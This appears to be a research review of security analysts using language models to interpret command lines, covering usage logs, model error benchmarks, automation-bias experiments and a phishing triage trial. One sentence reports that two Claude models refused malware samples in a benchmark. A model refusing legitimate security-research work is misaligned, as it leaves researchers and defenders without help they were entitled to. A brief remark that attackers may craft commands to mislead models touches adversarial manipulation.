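Analysts together sent fewer than 10 queries a day between May and August 2023 and more than 30 a day in January and February 2024. Part of this growth came from new users, since the number of active analysts rose from 18 in July to 25 in February. But queries more than tripled over the same period, so the average active analyst also sent more than twice as many.

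Use varied widely between analysts. One analyst sent 629 queries, a fifth of the total, and another ten sent 1,902 between them. The remaining 34 sent 559, or about 16 each over ten months. When Singh and colleagues recalculated the task shares without the heaviest users, the ranking of the most common tasks did not change, so those users alone do not explain the prominence of commands.

The uneven usage is a bigger problem for studying complacency, which shows only over many readings, and only eleven people here have that many. Someone who has asked 16 questions in ten months, some of them about grammar, has had little chance to become complacent. If the logs held evidence of checking habits, it would mostly be about those eleven.

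Growing use does not necessarily show growing trust. Lochner and Keplinger more or less assume that it does, and describe the operators as people who had "developed sufficient trust" in the system. Singh and colleagues think that repeated use for complex tasks hints at trust built through experience, but point out that they can't confirm this without asking the analysts, whom they could not contact for privacy reasons. Even if trust did grow, it may have been deserved. GPT-4 might have been right nearly every time, and the heavy users might have established this by checking carefully in the first few weeks.

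Growing complacency should lead each heavy user to ask fewer follow-up questions about commands over the ten months, but so would learning to ask a better first question. A decline within a user's queries would therefore not be enough to show complacency.

### The analysts who stopped

Disuse is harder to detect than misuse because the logs don't include commands that analysts never paste in. The closest evidence in the data comes from 13 analysts who used GPT-4 for only a month or two. Nine showed no sign of frustration. Another sent several command queries and then stopped for no reason the researchers could identify.

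The other three look more like breakdowns. One analyst got two wrong answers in a row, the second apparently a misclassification, and then ended the session. Another left immediately after GPT-4 refused a request. The third kept asking the model which version it was, perhaps because the interface did not make this clear.

The refusal is the best candidate for disuse, because a model that declines one request may still be good at explaining commands. The case of the analyst who got two wrong answers is less clear. Two errors in a row are weak evidence about a model's overall accuracy but stronger evidence about its accuracy on the kind of question this analyst was asking, so giving up may have been a sound decision. To call it disuse, we would need to know that GPT-4 would have helped with the next problem.

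A few of the 13 may not have stopped using the model. Anyone who first tried it in February 2024 would have had at most two calendar months of activity, because the data end on 7 March. Others may have stopped because they changed shifts or jobs.

A second group of six analysts stayed active for four to eight months and had mixed experiences. Two of them kept using the model after running into apparent errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that analysts will tolerate occasional mistakes if the model is useful enough, which seems plausible. That tolerance would also be well calibrated, since one bad answer is no reason to abandon a mostly reliable aid.

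However, an analyst will stop using the model because of a wrong answer only if she notices that it is wrong. Someone who never checks will recognise few errors and have little reason to stop. The analysts still using the model after ten months could therefore include both those who found it most useful and those who checked it least closely. The two who met errors and kept using it don't settle this, because the researchers identified the errors from the logs, and the analysts may not both have noticed them.

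### What the logs would need

To learn whether analysts check the model's reading of a command, a researcher would have to link each reading to the alert it was about. eSentire's analysts pasted text into a separate browser page, so the researcher would have to reconstruct that link afterwards. They could search the security console for the same command in the minutes before the query. An exact match would fail whenever an analyst had removed a user name to comply with the confidentiality policy, but the program names and options would often be enough to identify the command.

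Lochner and Keplinger propose a feature that would make this much easier, although their aim is to save time. Analysts would right-click a command in the console and get a reading there. The console could then link the reading to its alert and store it next to the analyst's later actions. It would also be easy to separate closures from escalations.

The most useful addition to the log would be the next tool the analyst opened. It would show whether she ran a decoder, opened a help page or searched for the parent process before closing the alert, and which kind of error that check could have caught. AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a simulation that measured something similar. Medical students prescribed drugs with and without computerised decision support, and they were less likely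 to consult outside references when they had the support, even when it was wrong.

That result is informative because it includes a comparison with unaided work. A SOC would need the same comparison, because its analysts skipped plenty of checks before chat models existed. It could compare alerts that the same analyst handled with and without a model's reading, though she presumably asks the model about the harder alerts. The logs would still not show when an experienced analyst checks a reading in her head. Analysts who know that someone is logging every window they open may well open more of them.

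Time to disposition is easier to collect. GPT-4's replies averaged 161 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An analyst who closes an alert 15 seconds after receiving such a reply probably hasn't read all of it, let alone checked it. A short interval can therefore rule out a check, but a long one may only mean that the analyst was interrupted. In the eSentire data, two-query conversations lasted a median of 2 minutes but a mean of nearly 16, and one 37-query conversation stretched over twelve days.

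For the same reason, faster work is ambiguous. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that organisations' adoption of generative AI was associated with a 30% lower mean time to resolve security incidents. They caution that unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion. Even if the tools caused the entire reduction, analysts could have saved the time on tedious lookups or on checks they should have made, and the average doesn't show which.

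Later reversals, in which someone reopens an alert that an analyst had closed, would come closest to showing harm, but they would be scarce. If one command reading in fifty was wrong in a way that mattered, the 950 command queries would include about 19 such errors; at a rate of one in 10,000, there would probably be none. Most of the 19 would stay hidden unless the SOC re-examined a random sample of closures. We might learn very little from a year of reversals at one company, whereas every reading provides some data on which tool the analyst used next.

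In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) matched the logs of an AI assistant they had built at a university SOC with the reports that analysts wrote when closing tickets. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts had reused the assistant's output in the report. This shows that the text reached the ticket, which the eSentire study could not establish. But an analyst could have filed the same report with or without checking the output.

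CSIRO has announced a follow-up study of two years of eSentire queries, which will also examine analysts' experiences and compare "outcomes with log data". If those outcomes include what happened to individual alerts, the researchers could at least separate the model's readings that came before a closure from those that came before an escalation, and see how long each analyst waited before deciding.

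## How often language models misread command lines

Nobody scored the answers that eSentire's analysts got from GPT-4, so the logs can't be used to estimate *q*, the chance that a reading is wrong in a way that changes the disposition. Researchers could estimate it by testing the models alone. They would give a model several hundred real command lines, some malicious and some harmless, have experts write down what each one does, and count the readings that would lead an analyst to close an alert she should have escalated. Nobody seems to have run such a test, although researchers have tested models on many related tasks.

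*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, defines a step for analysing commands, but its malware workflow skips that step because its designers ruled out calls to a language model during a run. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about malware. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the questions come from sandbox reports, which record what malware did on an isolated machine, so the model interprets observed behaviour rather than inferring it from a command. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) contains more than 36,000 obfuscated programs, all in JavaScript. *SENTINEL* (2026) does judge Windows command lines, and catches 81.8% of the malicious ones with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless commands. But because it is a trained classifier rather than a chat model, that figure measures the accuracy of its verdicts, not of an explanation.

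### Decoding errors

Current models rarely fail to decode a plain encoded string. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model in a side experiment. They recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 messages from texts containing Base64 strings, and each recovered between 53 and 55 of 56 from texts containing hexadecimal strings.

Real malware is harder for language models to read. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 634 malicious scripts, 75 of them in PowerShell, and asked ten models to list the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files in each script without running it. Two experts had worked out the correct lists by hand. Models were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported items that are right) with recall (the share of real items found). GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, with 65.4 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro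 with 65.0.

The depth of the encoding caused most of the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Terra found 92% of the items in plain text and 82% of those behind a single encoding such as Base64. It found 70% when there were two operations to undo, but only 19% when there were three or more. If the model failed independently at each step, a success rate of 82% per step would give about 68% for two steps and 56% for three. The two-step result is close to that estimate. The result for longer chains is far worse, but it is based on only 21 items. When a script computed the address as it ran, for example by assembling it in a loop, the model found 35%.

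Seven items in the benchmark needed only the conversion that PowerShell's encoded commands use. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered six of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro four and Gemini 2.5 Flash three. That is too few items to rank the models, but the results are a reason not to assume that near-perfect scores on tidy strings carry over to strings inside real scripts.

These figures probably overstate how often a current chat model misreads a command line. Newer models are available, and the PowerShell scripts averaged about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far longer than most command lines. A wrong address also doesn't always change how the analyst handles the alert. If a reading correctly explains that a command downloads and runs a hidden program but gets one letter of the address wrong, the analyst will still escalate. The models also had to write an analysis of each script, which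 is similar to explaining a command line, but Kim and colleagues scored only the lists.

Some decoding failures are obvious from the output. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused the samples, and the researchers left both models out of the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer for a quarter of the scripts. A decoder set to the wrong text encoding produces garbled output, though cyberwarrior76 warns that an inexperienced analyst may conclude from it that there was no text to find.

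The stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. When small models could not recover an address, they often copied an example from their instructions, such as "cdn.example.test", which an analyst would probably recognise as filler. The stronger models more often returned an address that was nearly right, such as "sports.ca" for "24sports.ca". An analyst would have to decode the string herself to find out that two characters were missing.

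### Overlooked and misdescribed options

There is little evidence on how often language models misread options. *Caruca* (2025) used a language model to turn the documentation of 120 commands into formal descriptions of their syntax, and 116 of the descriptions were perfect. Three of the other four had missing or spurious options. For `sort`, the model left out three options. This task was easier than answering an analyst's question because the model was given the documentation. A model reads a command mostly from memory unless it can look things up.

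Anyone who compares the reading with the command piece by piece can spot an overlooked option, but that comparison won't show whether an option's meaning is wrong. On Windows, `ping -t` keeps contacting another machine until somebody stops it, while on Linux `-t` limits how many network hops a message may make. A model that confused the two would write an equally fluent explanation. A program can check whether an option exists by searching the tool's help text, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does, but `-t` exists on both systems, so the wrong explanation would pass that test.

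### Right about the command, wrong about the intent

A language model's reading of a command line can be right about the decoded text and the options but wrong about why somebody ran the command. CyberDefenders lists device-management software, remote support tools and antivirus updates among the legitimate sources of encoded PowerShell. "This downloads a script from a server and runs it" could accurately describe an attack or any of these legitimate uses.

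In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on this kind of judgement, using logs from Windows and Linux machines. The models had no tools and could use only the text they received, much like a chat model with a pasted command. One task was to decide whether an alert belonged to a real attack. With the logs in a condensed format, four of the models flagged all ten attacks and GPT-5 mini flagged seven.

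GPT-5 also flagged 15 of 166 harmless stretches of log as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134. Gemini's perfect record on the real attacks is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize them, especially since a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any one stretch of the log containing it.

The researchers examined 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the name of a scheduled task, "clear_logs", as strong evidence of malicious activity, and GPT-5 inferred from a file's name that the file deleted security archives. An analyst who checked the logs would have found these names, but the models had misjudged the purpose behind them.

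Older results also suggest that models tend to err by flagging harmless commands as malicious. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* tested small open models on 2,000 PowerShell scripts, half of them malicious. Llama 3 caught nearly every malicious script, but one in five of its warnings was false. If chat models show the same tendency when they read a command on its own, they may misread malicious commands as benign fairly rarely, and the usual result of an error would be an unnecessary escalation.

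This evidence is limited because Splunk's models had to choose between "malicious" and "benign", whereas eSentire's analysts mostly asked for an explanation, which can reassure without giving a verdict. Attackers also control the text of a command and may write it to mislead the model. Anand and colleagues did not test for this, and ordinary scores may not reflect a model's vulnerability to it, as Cisco found with a model tuned for security work.

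Anand's team also used another language model to grade the models' explanations, and two of the researchers regraded a sample of 30. Average scores ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5, depending on the task. These scores are encouraging, but they cover only attacks that the models caught, so they leave out explanations that could lead an analyst to dismiss an attack the model missed.

Analysts can sometimes tell from the wording that a language model is guessing. In "this is probably part of a software update," the word "probably" signals speculation, and without it the analyst would have no such sign. With or without the word, the sentence contains no evidence of whether the update exists.

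### Adding a decoder or the logs

Many of these errors look avoidable if the model can run a decoder instead of decoding the text itself. Kim and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With simple decoding tools, the model found 73% of the plainly visible items, up from 67%, and copied far fewer examples from its instructions. But it found fewer of the items behind standard encodings, where a decoder should help most. The researchers attributed this partly to the extra tool calls, which made the model more likely to produce an answer that their software couldn't parse. A larger model would probably handle the tools better, but they didn't test one.

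The model needs the logs as well as the command line to judge whether a command belongs on a particular machine. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company activity into a working log console and gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, access to it. The model took one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and closed or escalated the alert. The sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack.

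Researchers ran the model in five ways, from a single pass with up to three searches to procedures in which it reviewed its own conclusion. The single pass did best but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst procedure closed 70.2%. Errors here leaned towards closing alerts, and the single pass raised only about one false alarm among 1,022 harmless alerts.

In the procedure that let each result guide the next search, the model wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, the closure rate was almost the same whether or not the searches found anything. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, but the model tended to treat it as evidence that nothing had happened. The link may not be causal, because some attacks may have been harder both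 to search for and to recognise. Empty searches also leave most of the errors unexplained, since only 211 of the 602 wrong closures across the five procedures came after searches that had all returned nothing.

An analyst who reads "no related activity found" cannot tell whether the search was sensible unless the console also shows her the query.

The model made more errors after reviewing its own decisions. In one procedure, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. An analyst who asks the same chat "are you sure?" prompts a similar review, so the second answer may be less reliable than the first.

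All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and 220 of them recorded the intruder scanning a web server for weak points. A SOC that escalated only a few of those 220 would still know about the scan, so the 40.4% figure does not mean that 40% of intrusions would go unnoticed. Hardly any of the alerts concerned a command line.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses three copies of the model. One investigates, another challenges its conclusion without seeing its private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, AIDA closed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to an analyst. They designed it around failures they had seen on these same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones. Even so, the drop from 40.4% to 3.1% came entirely from how they organised the work,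 so an error rate for GPT-4.1 means very little without a description of the set-up.

Amazon Web Services reports a similarly low rate of missed attacks for its agent, which investigates incidents in cloud systems. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on 794 simulated cases based on real incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and raised false alarms in 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). The company estimates that tier 2 analysts miss 10 to 15% of attacks and wrongly flag 20 to 30% of harmless cases.

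In the category closest to command lines, the execution of malicious files, the agent missed two of 54 attacks but flagged about 38 of 73 harmless cases as attacks, just over half. The 38 may be somewhat too high, because Begimher and colleagues' false-alarm rates for the four categories add up to about 100 cases, not 85. They attribute the poor result to limited records of what happened on the individual machine.

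The agent's account could be incomplete even when its verdict was right. In the attack cases, it found about 42% of the facts beyond the alert itself that experts expected an investigation to uncover. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) shows a comparable gap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident scenario, but it got every question right in 8 of 25 scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 5.

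### From error rates to *q*

The value of *q* depends on how many attacks were in the queue as well as on the miss rate, so the table applies the miss and false-alarm rates from the two triage studies to three different queues.

| Chance that a closed alert is an attack | 18% of alerts are attacks | 1% are attacks | 0.01% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single pass | 8.2% | 0.41% | 0.004% |
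| GPT-4.1 in AIDA | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Amazon's agent | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |

The 18% share comes from Tsegai's sample, and Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% share. With the illustrative costs used earlier for closing an alert, a five-minute check is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 0.26%. For every system in the table, *q* is above that threshold in the first queue and below it in the last. In the middle queue, whether the check is worthwhile depends on the system. The calculation assumes that a system misses the same proportion of attacks in every queue, which may well be false.

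These numbers describe decisions about whole alerts, most of which had no command line, so none of them is *q* for a command reading. The true figure could be lower, since models decode simple strings almost perfectly and, given only the text, seem to err towards suspicion. It could also be higher, because analysts presumably paste in the commands they find hardest, and a bare chat model has no information about the machine.

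The tests give some support for treating *q* as several numbers. When a command has a single encoded string and runs a well-known program, the model is unlikely to decode it wrongly, and nearly all the remaining risk is in judging whether the command belongs on that machine. Decoding mistakes become a serious risk when a command has three layers of encoding.

The share of pasted commands that are malicious matters about as much as the model does, and no benchmark can measure it. A SOC that logs its analysts' queries could estimate this share by matching a few hundred pasted commands to their alerts and having a senior analyst investigate each one from scratch.

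## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automated aids

A SOC can estimate from a model's error rate how many wrong readings to expect, but not how many its analysts would catch. For more than thirty years, psychologists have studied how well people catch an automated aid's errors, at first mostly with students in flight simulators and lately with doctors advised by a language model. None of these experiments involved a command line.

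### Steady automation and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The researchers recorded how often the participants noticed malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

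After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

The single-task result shows that the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. The other result compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. It is therefore better evidence about how constant reliability affects monitoring than about how high reliability does.

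### Errors that people make only with an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Eight flights of just over eight minutes contained 100 such events.

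Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the evidence against each instruction was on the same screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, on average, than students without the aid.

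| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. The loss may be somewhat overstated, because if the aid wrongly announced a red gauge, students without the aid had nothing to respond to and could hardly go wrong. The 1999 paper's published summary emphasises that unaided people did better, which is true of the monitoring failures but not of the total.

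The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So an analyst who knows that a model makes mistakes may still act on its next answer. Students who guessed a higher rate of wrong instructions did follow fewer of them, but that could be because people who check an aid see more of its errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors than the individuals. The second student in each pair was supposed to help with the monitoring but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. This result gives a SOC that relies on a second reviewer some reason to worry, particularly if the reviewer also has a queue. The parallel is loose, since a tier 2 analyst looks at the alert later and can start afresh, whereas the second student had to notice the event in the same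 few seconds as the first.

### What experience changes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training may still reduce the bias, since one kind of training in Skitka's second experiment reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed.

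Experience can reduce the bias too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that was presented as the output of a new AI product but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

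The very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points, while the beginners lost 60. They presumably did better because they could form their own view of the image. An analyst with ten years' experience can do the same for most commands, but she is unlikely to paste those into a chat model. She pastes in the ones she can't read, and with those she is closer to a beginner.

### Handing over more of the task

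Researchers have also varied how much of a task the machine does. As it does more, people generally perform better while it works and worse when it fails and they have to take over by hand, though some experiments found no decline after a failure. The decline tends to be greatest when the machine chooses what to do rather than only analysing the situation.

For command readings, the corresponding distinction is between "this command creates an administrator account" and "you can close this alert". eSentire's analysts mostly asked for the first kind of answer, which should be safer, but often got some of the second as well. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong reading. For example, a pilot whose autopilot disconnects knows that she has to fly the plane.

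### When a better model leaves fewer errors

Rarity alone makes errors harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people labelling images and varied the share that contained a target. People missed targets more often when they were rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, people missed more than half of the targets.

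Combining several people's answers gave worse results in that condition. If each person misses a target 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three misses it about 65% of the time. If any one of the three could raise the alarm, the group would miss only about 22% of targets but would also raise more false alarms.

Together with the 1993 experiment, this suggests that improving a model may make analysts less likely to catch each remaining error, because a model that is right nearly all the time is both steady and rarely wrong. The total number of missed errors would not necessarily rise.

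Suppose an older model misreads 50 of every 1,000 commands, and analysts catch 60% of those errors and miss 20. A newer model misreads only 10, but the analysts have grown so used to good answers that they catch only 20% of its errors and miss 8. They are now twice as likely to miss any single error, but they miss fewer than half as many in total. If the newer model had misread 30 commands, analysts with the same 20% catch rate would have missed 24 errors, more than they missed with the older model.

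In general, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the old and new error rates and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the shares of errors that analysts catch. Total misses fall when

*q*₂ / *q*₁ < (1 − *c*₁) / (1 − *c*₂)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.8, so the new model has to make fewer than half as many errors as the old one. If analysts stopped checking altogether, it would have to make fewer than 40% as many. If the analysts in a SOC had been catching 95% of errors and then stopped checking, the figure would be 5%. An upgrade that makes analysts relax could therefore do the most harm to the teams that check most carefully.

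Analysts can be checking too little even as the SOC's misses fall. If each of the newer model's 10 errors per 1,000 would change the disposition, a five-minute check is still worth about 19 minutes (0.01 × 0.8 × 2,400), using the earlier illustrative figures for closing an alert. Analysts who skipped it would be complacent. They would be right to keep checking but to value each check less than with the older model, when it was worth 96 minutes.

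The count also gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is. Models do worst on commands with several layers of encoding, and a command hidden that thoroughly may well be malicious. Eight missed errors of that kind could do more harm than twenty ordinary ones.

### Professionals given a language model's advice

Recent experiments with doctors come closer to the analyst's position, because a professional with a hard case gets an answer in prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors who are free to ignore the model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and could consult GPT-4o as they worked through six invented cases. One group got suggestions without errors, while the researchers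 inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group exposed to flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

This is good evidence that wrong advice can still do harm when doctors have taken a course and have a free choice. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so some of the gap may come from doctors who rejected a wrong suggestion and then had to manage without help.

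In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden.

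So the doctors would often have made the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of the assistant's effect on them, and it was not statistically significant. Over all cases, the share in which one of the doctor's three permitted diagnoses was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, although the adjudicators did not know which suggestions the doctors had seen.

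The form of a model's answer seems to affect how accurate its users are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

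When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. The figure was 25.0% or 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct, and 63.3% or 80.0% with the ranked list. The list and the reasoning were both around 200 words long, so length alone can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps a list of alternatives looks as though somebody has already considered and rejected them.

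These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 wrong in each format. They also include radiologists who would have reached the wrong answer anyway. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage of reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong.

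The result is mildly encouraging for command readings, because explaining a command option by option resembles the step-by-step format. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), however, reports a discouraging result. Its participants judged whether AI-generated answers were true, using the source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. Both the passages and the explanation made them faster without reducing their overall accuracy. But people who saw the explanation relied on the AI more than people with only the document, and were worse at detecting its errors. People who saw the retrieved passages relied on the AI less.

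The results may differ because the radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to check the reasoning against it, while in the other experiment people could read the explanation instead of the document. An analyst who knows PowerShell can likewise check each step of an explanation against the command. For an analyst who doesn't, and so has only the explanation, the equivalent of a retrieved passage would be the relevant lines of the help page, which at least come from a source other than the model.

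Even specialists looking for errors miss many. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review a language model's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four points. When a model wrongly describes a command line as benign, the error can be similarly small, such as one clause missing from an otherwise accurate paragraph.

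The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the model was wrong and 17% where it was right. The low revision rate for planted errors is not necessarily a failure, because an expert can be right to keep their own rating when the model's is wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a counterexample from real clinics. Researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the physician had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. They took this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting its text, whereas analysts at the university SOC mentioned earlier usually reused their assistant's output. The physicians may have written their own notes because they could question and examine the patient. The notes do not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

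### What carries over to command readings

The effect of workload probably carries over best to security analysts. A volunteer given one command in a quiet room resembles the single-task participants of 1993, who caught failures easily, so such a test would make analysts look more careful than they are with a full queue.

The aid was silent or wrong at 12% of events in Skitka's experiment, and wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's. If a chat model misreads 2% of commands, analysts get much less practice at catching its errors, and the prevalence effect suggests that they would catch a smaller share of them.

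A language model's fluency makes every answer look equally competent, which resembles the steady reliability of the 1993 routine, though this is an argument by analogy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

The timing in these experiments does not match an analyst's work. Skitka's students were steering throughout and had ten seconds before a red gauge returned to normal. An analyst can leave the model's reading on the screen for as long as her queue allows, including while she runs a decoder. In the 1993 experiment, complacency took 20 minutes to appear, a period with no obvious equivalent for someone who consults a model twice a day.

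The use of students matters less than it once did, because the effect also appeared in radiologists, who followed wrong suggestions as well. The students' error rates are still a poor guide to those of professionals, since the students took part for course credit and nobody was harmed if they missed a gauge.

The medical experiments mostly recorded only the final answer, so their results usually don't show whether someone checked a wrong diagnosis and missed the error or didn't check it at all. A radiologist who studies the scan and comes to agree with a wrong diagnosis enters the same answer as one who never looked closely.

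## Controlled trials with security analysts

Microsoft has run the closest security equivalent of those medical experiments, testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some of the analysts saw an AI agent's verdict on each email, including a few planted errors. The trial used emails rather than command lines, but it measures how often professionals accept an AI's wrong advice about a possible attack.

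### The phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each a queue of 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked in random order and heard nothing about AI. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a file with its explanation. Their queue began with the emails the agent had called malicious. A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts, and did not know an agent had sorted them. Everyone could look at screenshots of each email, its text, links and attachments. They had to label each email "malicious" or "not malicious", and could not go back.

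The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors. For ten of the attacks, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and replaced the explanation with one from a similar harmless email. An attack that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono also changed the verdict on five harmless emails to "malicious". Every queue contained one error of each type, along with four attacks and 19 harmless emails that had correct verdicts.

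Bono told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time. These rates matched their queues exactly. The table shows how often analysts got each kind of email wrong. The control group saw the same kinds of email without the verdicts.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Missed it | 12% | 18% |
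| Attack, wrongly called not malicious | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | Flagged it | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Flagged it | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the two middle rows were statistically significant. The first two rows are the most useful to compare, because Bono drew both from nearly the same set of attacks. In both rows, unaided analysts missed 17 or 18% of the attacks. Analysts who saw a verdict missed 12% when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

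Some of that gap may come from the order of the queue. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the fifth email, among 19 harmless ones, and people tend to miss rare targets. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown of errors covers only the other two groups.

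Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. That is clearly right in the literal sense, since 46% of the aware group overruled the false one, and the group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. By the same standard, they did not rubber-stamp "not malicious" verdicts either, since 54% overruled the false one. The two cases differ mainly in what analysts did without the agent. Nearly half the control group flagged those five harmless emails, so a false "malicious" verdict could do little additional damage.

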